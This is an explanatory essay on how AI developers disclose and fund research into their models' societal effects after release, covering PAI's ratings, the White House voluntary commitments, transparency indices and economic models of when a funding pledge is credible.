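# AI developers' funding and staffing of research on societal effects after release: what counts as a credible commitment

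## What are AI developers asked to disclose about funding impact research?

The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings AI developers together with universities and civil-society groups, asks developers to tell the public what they have promised for societal-impact research. This research studies how AI in use affects people and institutions, including its effects on jobs, wellbeing, education and the environment. Many developers have promised money or staff for it. AI developers are the companies and institutes that train and release general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some sources call them model providers and their models foundation models. The period after a model's release, when people are using it, is usually called "post-deployment".

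### Research on models already in use

Suppose an economist wants to know whether chatbots are changing the demand for junior office staff. She could take records of what people ask a chatbot to do, match those tasks to occupations, and compare hiring over several years between occupations with heavy and light chatbot use. Parts of this design already exist. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), a report for PAI by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, lists among its examples Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on people's use of the company's Claude models, and a Microsoft and LinkedIn study that combined a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries with LinkedIn's hiring trends. The comparison is the hard part because occupations with heavy chatbot use may be shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, and the economist needs enough years of data to tell the difference.

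A psychologist studying teenagers' wellbeing would face different difficulties. She might recruit 2,000 teenagers, record how often they use chatbots and what for, and ask about their sleep, mood and loneliness every three months for two years. If the heavy users turn out lonelier, that alone wouldn't show that chatbots made them so, because lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether the heavy use or the loneliness came first. Usage logs from the developer would also help, because people remember their own screen time badly.

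PAI has treated testing a model before release and studying its effects afterwards as separate activities since it published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023. Under that guidance, a developer's staff check the model for bias, harmful output and foreseeable misuse before release. For the most capable models, staff and outside experts also deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). After release, the developer monitors the system in use. PAI also recommends, beyond its minimum, that the developer assess the system's real-world effects with outside researchers. For the most capable models that developers offer through their own interfaces, the minimum does include assessing severe risks to employment and sharing the findings.

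Impact research takes longer than pre-release testing. Testers can rerun a test on a model a week later, but impact researchers study people, who change slowly and for many reasons at once. Pratt and Tanjaya concede that researchers may not be able to attribute an effect to one model, and that broad economic effects may take years to become measurable. They still call the present focus on evaluations and benchmarks "time-bound and insufficient", because a good test score does not translate directly into safety in a complex society. Because impact research is slow, it needs funders willing to pay for the full length of a study, which may be three years.

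### What PAI asks for, and why

Technology companies, civil-society organisations and academic institutions set up PAI with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It is a US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status. It has well over a hundred partners, including the BBC, UNICEF, the American Civil Liberties Union and many of the developers it assesses. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Lucy Smith, 2026) names the 13 developers in PAI's latest assessment. Seven of them appear on the partner list in *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), and Anthropic is one of the six that do not.

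That overlap extends to money, with companies supplying 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy the other 47%, according to the same annual report. *Transparency and Governance* describes PAI's safeguards: PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support that no donor can tie to a programme, its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and directors do not decide the results of individual projects. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular finding. They do less about PAI's reliance on its corporate partners, without which it would be a much smaller organisation, and that reliance is relevant when PAI grades them.

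PAI's request is part of a longer list. Pratt and Tanjaya set out four practices for documenting what models do after release: sharing usage information, enabling and sharing research on societal impact, reporting incidents, and sharing user feedback. They split each practice into "processes", or activities a developer can carry out. Under the research practice, processes 2.1 to 2.3 cover reporting on labour, the environment and synthetic content (such as AI-generated images and audio), and process 2.4 covers access for outside researchers. Their table of developer ratings lists process 2.5, which covers resources, as "Disclosure of organizational resourcing commitments and dedicated funding commitments towards post-deployment societal impacts".

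On a plain reading, a resourcing commitment is a stated promise of money, staff, computing power or data for a purpose, and a dedicated funding commitment is a sum of money reserved for that purpose alone. But the wording changes within the report. When Pratt and Tanjaya first list the processes, they describe 2.5 as the "dedication of resources and funding to aid research efforts", with no mention of disclosure. A third version, in a table of obstacles, has developers both disclose and dedicate. The difference matters because a developer could dedicate $5 million to outside research without disclosing it, or disclose a $5 million commitment and never spend the money. Pratt and Tanjaya worked mainly from public documents when they rated adoption of the process as high, so their rating depends on what developers had announced.

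In all three versions, PAI also names no minimum sum, period or reporting format, and does not ask developers to report later what happened to the money. A developer can therefore satisfy process 2.5 with either a credible commitment, which is a promise it has good reason to keep even when keeping it becomes costly, or a symbolic pledge, which is a promise so easy to make and to break that a company with no intention of acting could make it too. The process also does not cover additionality, meaning whether the money pays for work that would not otherwise have happened. A company could relabel an existing team as its "societal impact programme" and disclose that without doing any new research.

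PAI's reasons for asking apply to the research practice as a whole. Pratt and Tanjaya found that universities, civil-society groups and other watchdogs lead much of the research on labour and environmental effects, often without the information that developers hold. Developers can provide access to models, data and money. So Pratt and Tanjaya want them to pay for in-house research and also to support external research with "dedicated long-term funding opportunities" and clear rules for access. The research is also meant to help governments, which need evidence of actual harms and benefits to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost.

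Market pressure discourages these disclosures, since usage data can help a rival and published evidence of harm can invite lawsuits. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found through interviews with developers that companies give disclosure low priority unless it helps a product's adoption or satisfies a compliance rule, even on subjects such as costs, where only the developer has authoritative information. Research budgets seem to be another such subject, because a university knows what it received from a developer but cannot know the developer's total research funding. PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients, and that private disclosure cannot produce the trust that public disclosure can.

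### The forms a resource can take

Cash is the most useful form of support for most researchers because it pays for whatever the study needs, such as a survey firm or a research assistant's salary. Anthropic's grant programme for independent research on users' wellbeing is an example. In-house research consists mostly of staff time, which a company can report as a number of people or as their salaries. The two give very different impressions, since twenty well-paid employees may cost more than a sizeable grant programme.

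Computing power means time on the specialised processors that run AI models, which outside researchers can use for their own experiments. Usage credits are narrower, covering only free use of the developer's own models, and may be given in place of cash or alongside it. Anthropic's offer of free Claude subscriptions to scientists is similar. Credits are hard to value. Suppose a developer gives a university $100,000 of credits at list price, and serving that much use costs the developer $40,000 in electricity and hardware. The developer will probably use the larger number in its press release. If half the credits expire unused, the university has received $50,000 worth of service and the developer has spent $20,000. Credits also can't be used to pay research participants, such as teenagers who fill in a questionnaire.

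Data has no list price, but it may be worth more than cash to the economist's study of junior staff. She can raise money from a science foundation, but only the developer has the records of what people do with its chatbot. Pratt and Tanjaya treat access to data as a form of support equal to funding. The main obstacles they describe are privacy law, contracts with business customers and the wish to keep market-sensitive details from competitors.

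Company shares are the newest form of funding commitment. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit some of its stock to a fund for public purposes. The value of such a promise rises and falls with the value of the company. One per cent of a developer worth $50 billion is worth $500 million on the day of the announcement, but $250 million if the valuation later halves. Before shares can fund a researcher's salary, someone has to sell them, borrow against them or wait for a dividend, and selling can be slow when the stock is not publicly traded.

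### From announcement to publication

Research money passes through six stages, and a funding figure means little unless the reader knows which stage it refers to. The stages can differ widely, as a hypothetical grant shows.

In January a developer announces $10 million over three years for research on AI and teenagers. The money is now a pledge, a sum announced but not yet paid. By announcing it, the developer has already done what the disclosure wording of process 2.5 describes. In March its finance department puts $3 million into the year's budget, and the remaining $7 million depends on future budgets. In June a panel picks the psychologist with the 2,000 teenagers, and the developer signs an award of $600,000. Of this, $450,000 is cash in three yearly instalments and $150,000 is usage credits, which she plans to use to sort interview transcripts. In September the first cash instalment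 reaches her university. This is a disbursement, money that has reached a recipient. By the end of December she has spent $40,000 of it, mostly on recruiting families.

Assume, to keep the sums simple, that hers is the only award so far. The programme then looks like this on 31 December:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced | $10,000,000 |
| Budgeted | $3,000,000 |
| Awarded | $600,000 |
| Paid in cash | $150,000 |
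| Spent from the cash grant | $40,000 |
| Published | No results yet |

A spokesman could truthfully give any of the dollar figures as the company's "funding for research on teenagers," though the largest is 250 times the smallest. The gap alone is not evidence of bad faith, because careful selection takes months and a university should not spend a three-year grant in its first quarter. It becomes a concern if it hasn't closed after several years.

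In this case it mostly closes. The other two instalments arrive on time. The team uses only $50,000 of its credits before they expire, so the $600,000 award delivers $500,000 of support, counting the credits at list price. The paper comes out in the fourth year, after the programme has ended. Publication counts as a separate stage because the public learns nothing from an unpublished study. If the developer had stopped paying after the first instalment, the January announcement could still be on its website, but the psychologist would have a baseline survey and no funding for the follow-up.

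### The bodies that make the promises

A developer's legal form affects who can reverse its commitment to fund research. In an ordinary company, management usually sets the research budget each year and can cut it as it would cut advertising. Management answers to the directors, who answer to the shareholders.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh against profit. Anthropic is one, and the purpose in later versions of its charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit ..." (quoted in Willison, 2026). This purpose gives directors a reason to fund impact research and some defense if shareholders object, but it does not oblige them to spend any particular amount. A director could argue in good faith that building better models serves humanity more.

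A nonprofit foundation that holds company shares is a separate legal body with its own board, and charity law restricts its assets to charitable purposes, so the company cannot simply take the money back. The best-known example in AI is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI. But much of what such a foundation can spend depends on the value of its shares, so if it pays for research into the harms of the company's chatbot, that funding depends partly on the chatbot's commercial success.

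A wholly owned fund can look like a charity from outside, but it is legally quite different because the company still owns it. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, the recipient of the shares that Anthropic has committed, is a limited liability company (LLC) of this type. Anthropic said it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) for flexibility between different forms of giving, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Work that has commercial as well as public value, such as AI safety research, stays inside the main company. An LLC's flexibility is useful if the best way to help displaced workers turns out to be something a charity is not allowed to do. An LLC also leaves the company with more control than a charity would, because the company can revise the fund's purposes unless the fund's own terms say otherwise.

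## How many developers disclose such commitments, and what do the counts measure?

PAI's "high" rating for process 2.5 means only that, by PAI's count, at least seven of the 12 developers in its 2025 report had disclosed a resourcing or funding commitment for societal-impact research by November 2024. The rating is weaker evidence of funding than it sounds, because most of the examples PAI published for the process are signatures on a set of voluntary commitments to the White House that don't specify any sum of money.

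### How PAI counted

Pratt and Tanjaya picked one model or model family from each of 12 developers. They took open models, which outsiders can download and run themselves, from the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. The models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI remain under their developers' control. The sample is mainly from the US and the EU and includes no Chinese developer.

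For each developer and each process, Pratt and Tanjaya searched public information and made a yes-or-no judgement. They then asked the developers to check the findings and add to them, but got no response from Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI or Stability AI. The number of yeses set the rating:

| Rating | Developers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Low | 1 to 3, or any number of partial cases |
| Medium | 4 to 6 |
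| High | 7 to 12 |

A process that seven developers have adopted gets the same top rating as one that all 12 have adopted. The report prints only this rating, and the evidence for each developer is in a linked spreadsheet.

PAI rated only two of the 17 processes high. These were process 2.5 and telling users how to give feedback, where the examples include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. Eight processes were rated low, and three had no adopters. Reporting on labour, the environment and synthetic content was all rated low, so developers appear to be much better at promising support for impact research than at reporting impacts.

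I think a good part of that gap comes from the standard of proof.

PAI required developers to publish figures for environmental reporting, but required no comparable figures for funding commitments. BigCode, IBM and Meta published their computing use, energy use and carbon emissions, Stability AI published its energy use and carbon emissions, and Microsoft published only its computing use. Together, these disclosures earned a low rating. On labour, PAI's examples include work by or with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Four full adopters would have earned a medium rating, so PAI presumably treated some of that work as partial adoption.

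Pratt and Tanjaya state that they did not assess the quality of what they counted. They give the example of two developers that both report monitoring for misuse, though one may catch far more of it. Similarly, a $50 million research programme and a sentence on a company blog each count as one yes. They meant their written commentary to supply the missing detail, but for process 2.5 it only lists signatories and describes one child-safety tool.

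Staff at some of the assessed developers also helped refine the practices and could comment on the draft before publication. PAI's working group drew on 18 organisations and included employees of Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which are five of the 12 developers assessed. Other members came from organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the African Content Moderators Union. Contributors sent more than 100 comments on the draft, and PAI accepted the vast majority while keeping authorship. None of this shows that a company got a better rating by taking part.

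### What counted as a funding commitment

The annex to the 2025 report lists six documents for process 2.5. Five concern the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House secured from AI companies: the government's fact sheet and pages from Inflection, Microsoft, Cohere and Google. The sixth is Stability AI's announcement that it had joined the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. Membership gives the company digital fingerprints of known abuse images so that it can block them. This is a worthwhile safeguard, but it isn't research into the effects of AI. Pratt and Tanjaya give no funding or staffing figures for any of the six.

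The annex is described as a selection, so PAI may have held better evidence than it shows. The annex names eight of the 12 developers as signatories to the voluntary White House commitments, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a fuller list that adds IBM. Those nine signatures alone would be enough to pass the threshold of seven, without any evidence of grants.

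The annex does list funding programmes, but under process 2.4, which covers access for outside researchers. Cohere, Google, Meta and Microsoft are listed there as providing grants, fellowships and other support. The table compares the two kinds of evidence.

| Developer | Signed the White House commitments | Appears in PAI's examples of support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | No | No |
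| Anthropic | July 2023 | No |
| BigCode | No | No |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No |

If only the four developers in the right-hand column counted, the rating for process 2.5 would drop to medium, the same rating PAI gave process 2.4. A thorough search might find more funders, but it might also disqualify some of those listed, since a general doctoral fellowship can go to a student who has no interest in AI's effects on society.

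There is a reasonable case for counting signatures, because the signatories publicly promised to prioritise research on societal risks, and process 2.5 covers resourcing commitments as well as dedicated funds. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that developers' research funding align with government-coordinated voluntary commitments, such as the American ones, so they evidently see the signatures and the funding as parts of one effort. But a signature with no resources attached looks like a partial case at best, and on PAI's scale any number of partial cases gets a low rating. Nine signatures could therefore support a high or a low rating, depending on whether they were counted as full or partial cases, which the rating doesn't show.

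The choice matters in practice because PAI attaches advice to each rating. A low rating means that the field needs more work, while a high one means that future work should focus on finding and agreeing on best practices. Pratt and Tanjaya accordingly ask developers to "continue to commit to funding and resourcing" impact research, which assumes that they have been doing so.

### What the signatories promised

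The eight items in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) cover testing before release, sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased models, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated content, publishing reports on capabilities and limits, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

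The seventh item is the one relevant to research funding. Its heading commits companies to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and gives bias, discrimination and privacy as examples. In the text below it, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks. The text does not specify a sum, number of staff, deadline or recipient.

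The seventh item also doesn't mention jobs. The eighth commits companies to supporting education and training so that workers can prosper from AI, which is different from studying how many workers lose their jobs to it. A company could keep its word on the seventh item by only testing models for bias before release, without funding any post-deployment research.

Eight more companies made similar commitments in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again includes a commitment to prioritise research on societal risks, with bias and privacy as the examples. It is hard to hold a company to "prioritise" without a baseline. A developer with a $1 billion research budget could say it had given societal risks a higher priority whether it moved $1 million or $100 million into work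 on them.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Until then, nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, noted at the time in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement gave no method for holding the companies accountable. A promise on those terms is easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of how much a company will spend.

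### What the compliance study found

Two years later, Wang and colleagues tried to determine whether the companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied each one to all 16 signatories, making 480 yes-or-no judgements. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Scores were worst for protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

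These figures are a very weak measure of funding for impact research. Wang and colleagues turned the seventh commitment into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company could plausibly score four out of four with a post about its trust and safety team, a paper on making models harder to misuse, a new privacy setting and some parental controls, even if it had funded no research on employment or loneliness. This is mainly a fault of the commitment, because the researchers deliberately followed its wording.

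A low score is also ambiguous, because only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A company might do the work and still score zero because it never disclosed it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies which make high-profile public promises should expect the public to judge them on public evidence. That seems a fair standard of accountability, but it means that their study, like PAI's, measures what developers disclose and gives only indirect evidence of what they do.

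Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. But those companies are also among the largest in the field, with more staff to do safety work and write about it, and they might have done most of it without signing. Showing that signing changed their behaviour would require comparing what each company did before and after signing, ideally against similar companies that never signed.

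Wang and colleagues recommend that companies signing future agreements publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they had done for each commitment and whether they had done anything differently because of it. They also recommend that each commitment include a specific goal and the evidence that would show it was completed. For research funding, companies would give a sum, a date and a list of recipients, along with the previous year's figure for comparison.

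### PAI's 2026 report

PAI published its second progress report in April 2026. The sample grew to 13 developers, with Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek joining and Inflection and BigCode leaving. According to Smith, the number of processes rose from 18 to 19, and the review covered more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

The headline ratings differ in type from those of 2025. In its summary, Partnership on AI gives each of the four practices one rating for "practice leaders" and another for the rest of the field. It does not rate process 2.5 or any other process separately. Both groups made moderate progress on enabling and sharing research on societal impact.

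The 2025 rating describes how many developers had adopted a process by a certain date, while the 2026 rating describes change over a year, so "moderate" in 2026 is not evidence of a fall from "high" in 2025. A developer that disclosed the same funding commitment in both years would have adopted the process but made no progress on that point. The 2026 rating also combines funding with labour reporting, environmental reporting and the rest of the practice, so a new labour study could raise it even if research budgets fell that year.

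The summary page also has inconsistent ratings for usage information, meaning data on who uses a model and for what. The rest of the field's progress is rated "limited" in one version of the ratings and "moderate" in another. This is probably a mistake in preparing the page, and "limited" fits better with PAI's written finding that the rest of the field often lags. Quotations of the rating may differ depending on which version was used.

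PAI's written findings are more informative than its ratings. PAI reports that the public has more information than ever on AI usage and possible labour-market effects, but still doesn't know how common harms, serious incidents or broader societal impacts are. Developers have warned of risks to entry-level workers but have published no research on worker abuse or on how they source the labour behind their models. Published research is indirect evidence of funding, because somebody must have paid for it. The publications suggest that developers have put resources into studying how customers use their products, but very little into studying the people who label data and moderate content for them. None of the seven insights on the summary page concerns research budgets or staffing.

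In July 2026, Partnership on AI announced two new tools, including a Global AI Progress Hub, to track whether commitments to responsible AI lead to real progress. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof", meaning a verified and shared baseline of good practice. For research funding, such a baseline would have to start with amounts paid.

### Two other measures of disclosure

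*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known ranking of developers' openness, is less favorable than PAI's rating. It found that the average score had dropped from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that companies were especially opaque about the impact of their models after release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the 2023 average at 37, so the drop reversed nearly all of the previous year's gain.

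Some of that drop comes from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025 and that a disclosure now had to be useful to count. Some companies also declined to submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information on six of them by hand. xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14.

The 2025 edition focuses more on how companies run themselves, and a question about research staff would naturally belong there. But a company's total combines points from many subjects, from training data to use after release, so a developer could score well without funding any impact research, or fund it generously and score badly because it hides its training data. The index is better evidence that developers who promise to support research on their models' impact still tell the public little about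 it.

The index and PAI's ratings are not fully independent of each other. PAI used companies' earlier disclosures to the index as evidence on usage and environmental reporting. The experts PAI consulted for its 2025 report included Kevin Klyman of Stanford, who worked on both the index and the White House compliance study.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel and colleagues, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources. Its interviews with developers offer the best explanation of why the gap persists. If companies mostly disclose what helps a product or satisfies a compliance rule, signing a White House commitment is an easy choice because it brings good publicity and takes one announcement. Publishing an itemised research budget attracts few customers and, where no law requires it, does not help with compliance.

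That study is also of limited use for judging research funding because it covers evaluations of the models themselves and leaves out effects on society as a whole. It would exclude, for example, an economist's three-year study of chatbots and junior office jobs, even if a developer had paid for all of it.

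## What separates a credible promise of money from a symbolic one?

A company can abandon a $100 million pledge just as it can abandon the White House commitments, though the pledge looks more serious. Whether it does depends largely on what it would lose. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

### Why words alone carry little information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who has to act on the sender's message. They showed that the sender in effect reveals only a range containing the truth, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if the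 two sides want exactly the same thing, but the message conveys no information if their interests are directly opposed.

Suppose a developer privately plans to spend between zero and $100 million on societal-impact research, and outsiders think every figure equally likely. The developer wants them to believe a figure $10 million above the truth, because a slight overestimate helps it but a large one would bring demands it can't meet. If it named an exact sum, it would add $10 million, outsiders would learn to subtract $10 million, and the developer would then add more. It can credibly tell them only whether the plan is "modest" (below $30 million) or "major" (above it). Outsiders guess the middle of the range they hear, which is $15 million for "modest" and $65 million for "major". A developer planning exactly $30 million wants them to believe $40 million, which is $25 million from both guesses,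 so either word serves it equally well. Developers with smaller plans do better with "modest", and those with larger plans do better with "major".

If the developer wanted outsiders to overestimate its planned spending by $25 million or more, they would learn nothing from what it said. The same is true of a company that always prefers to look more generous, since it would say "major" whatever it planned.

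*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at the opposite extreme from models in which outsiders can verify what a speaker says, so the speaker can stay silent but can't lie. An audited figure for last year's grants comes close to being verifiable in this way, but a pledge can't, because no auditor can verify a payment that hasn't happened yet. A company that wants people to believe its pledge therefore has to give them some reason to think it will still want to pay when the money is due.

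### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a person can give himself a reason to keep his word. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so his claim becomes true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. The weakness is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Similarly, a company's promise to forfeit money means little if the company controls the body that would collect it.

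A promise is more credible when someone can enforce it. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, because nobody would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. Where no court will enforce a promise, a company can stake its reputation instead, but Schelling adds that this works only if the public knows both what the company promised and what it did.

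These ideas give a simple condition. Let C be the cost still to be paid, q the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and L the company's loss if they do, including lost trust, departing staff and any damages. A company guided only by money keeps its promise when

C < q × L

Suppose a company has pledged $100 million and would lose $300 million if the public caught it defaulting. Nobody tracks its payments closely, so its chance of getting caught is 20%.

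| Arrangement | Cost still to pay (C) | Expected loss from default (q × L) | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regular reporting | $100m | 0.2 × $300m = $60m | Default, by $40m |
| Regular reporting raises q to 0.8 | $100m | 0.8 × $300m = $240m | Pay, by $140m |
| Half paid in advance, no regular reporting | $50m | 0.2 × $300m = $60m | Pay, by $10m |

With these figures, the company pays if the chance of detection is above one in three. Advance payment also works, but only by a small margin, and it might fail if the public is more forgiving towards a company that has already paid half. If that reduced L to $240 million, the expected loss would be $48 million and the company would keep the second $50 million. The company must also be unable to take the advance back, because moving $50 million into a fund it can empty leaves C at $100 million.

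Paying by instalments does less to secure a one-way pledge than a mutual one. Schelling describes two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they split the gifts into small consecutive payments, neither ever risks more than one payment on the other's good faith. A research pledge usually runs in one direction, and the university has little to withhold if the developer stops paying. C is still the full $100 million on the day of the announcement, however many instalments there are. But a published schedule raises q, because anyone can notice that the June payment didn't arrive.

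Vagueness lowers q even when nobody hides anything. One of Schelling's examples is a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", which leaves no reliable way to measure compliance. A developer's promise to "prioritise" research has the same problem. Even if a proven breach would cost the developer $1 billion, that penalty wouldn't deter it, because nobody could prove a breach.

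### Share buybacks as a test

Share buybacks, in which a company announces that it will spend money buying its own shares, provide some evidence on how reporting affects corporate promises. *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* (Baker, Veit and Powell) notes that the share price typically rises on the announcement, which gives firms a reason to announce more than they mean to buy, although doing so deliberately is illegal. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) explains that American companies had to announce these programmes but did not have to carry them out, and that until a new disclosure rule they did not have to report whether they had bought any shares.

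The rule seems to have made a large difference. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises a study that followed buybacks for 20 months after each announcement. Before the rule, firms completed 62.6% of the announced amount on average, and 41% of firms completed all of it. After the rule, those figures rose to 80.3% and 60%.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better business conditions. Firms may also have started announcing smaller programmes once they knew that investors would see the results, but that would make their announcements more believable too. Too much cynicism would be a mistake, since the earlier figures show that firms carried out well over half of what they had announced even when they didn't have to report it.

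A firm that doesn't complete an announced buyback wasn't necessarily bluffing. SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) describes a model in which the announcement attracts speculators, who study the firm and discover that its shares are worth more than the market thought. If the shares were badly underpriced, this scrutiny corrects the price and the firm doesn't need to buy. An AI developer could occasionally have a similar excuse for not spending what it pledged on research, for example if its announcement prompted a government to fund the same studies, but it should then be able to name those studies.

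### Putting something at risk

Raising L is the other way to strengthen a promise. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) studies this in contracts between firms, using the old practice of exchanging hostages as a model. A supplier must invest in specialised equipment before it knows whether the buyer will confirm an order. If the buyer cancels, the equipment is worthless.

An example with invented numbers illustrates his model. A product will be worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The supplier spends $10 on specialised equipment in advance, and another $30 if it makes the product. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, and the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that. They therefore lose the sales where the product is worth between $30 and $50, even though it would be worth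 making once the equipment is in place. If the buyer instead posts a $10 deposit that the supplier keeps on cancellation, the supplier can break even at $40. Because cancelling now costs the buyer $10, the buyer goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than $30.

A university that recruits 2,000 families for a three-year study is in the supplier's position, because it can't recover the cost of recruiting them if the money stops after a year. It can't easily charge more for that risk, so it will probably plan a shorter study or hire staff on one-year contracts. A deposit equal to its unrecoverable costs would let it plan for the full three years.

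The party holding a deposit may provoke a breach, or seize on a technicality, to keep it. In Williamson's "ugly princess" example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because he would suffer just as much from losing her but his counterpart has less reason to keep her. The equivalent for a research pledge is a deposit that goes to an unrelated charity if the developer defaults. That would punish the developer without giving the university a reason to provoke a default, but the university would get no compensation. A deposit also won't deter the developer if the university is too afraid of losing its next grant to claim it.

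Companies may reasonably object that they can't foresee conditions three years ahead. The parties to a 32-year coal supply contract quoted by Williamson had the same worry. They agreed that a price more than 10% from the market price would count as a hardship, that they would then have 60 days to agree on an adjustment, and that an arbitrator would decide if they failed. A research pledge could have a similar clause, for example allowing a cut if revenue fell by a stated percentage, so that the company has some flexibility but can't decide alone when the promise lapses.

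### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that a company acts as a single decision-maker and cares only about money, but real companies sometimes want the research itself. If the company in the example valued the results at $50 million, perhaps because they would help it design a safer product, the net cost of paying would be only $50 million, and it would pay even without regular reporting. Employees who joined because of the company's public promises may also leave if it breaks them, which raises L, or tell a journalist, which raises q.

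The condition also omits factors that make default more likely. The executive who cuts the research budget gets the savings this year, while the loss of trust may come three years later and fall on a successor. A company close to bankruptcy has little reputation left to protect and may be unable to pay. Outsiders also rarely know L, and the company itself may be guessing. The condition is therefore more useful for judging how a particular term affects the incentive to default than for predicting what a given company will do.

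### When a pledge reveals intent

A promise can be credible even if the company making it has no interest in the research. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an act that takes money or effort reveals something about the person who performs it. In its example, employers can't see how productive applicants are. Less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2, but each unit of education takes effort worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a more productive worker who gets the education is left with 1.25 after subtracting the effort, which beats the basic wage. A less productive worker would be left with 0.5, so doesn't get it. Education reveals productivity even if it teaches nothing, as long as the required amount is between 1 and 2 units. If it took both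 groups the same effort, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

The credibility of a research pledge depends on whether a company indifferent to the research would also find it worth making. Suppose announcing a $100 million pledge earns any company goodwill worth $70 million. Without regular reporting, an indifferent company can announce the pledge, default, and expect to lose $60 million as a result, for a net gain of $10 million. A company that values the research at $50 million gains $20 million by announcing the pledge and paying it. Since both companies gain, readers may not be able to tell from the press releases which one will pay.

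With regular reporting, defaulting would cost the indifferent company $240 million on average. If it announced a pledge, its cheapest option would be to pay the $100 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so it doesn't announce one. The sincere company still does, so the pledge now reveals intent. In general, for a pledge to reveal intent, the goodwill must be worth less than both the cost of paying (C) and the average cost of defaulting (qL), but more than C minus the value a sincere company puts on the research.

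If the goodwill were worth $120 million, both companies would announce the pledge and, with regular reporting, both would pay it. The pledge would be fully credible, but no one could infer either company's intent from it. That may not bother a researcher who needs a salary, but a company paying for goodwill has reason to prefer studies that won't embarrass it, so it matters who chooses the questions and who can stop publication.

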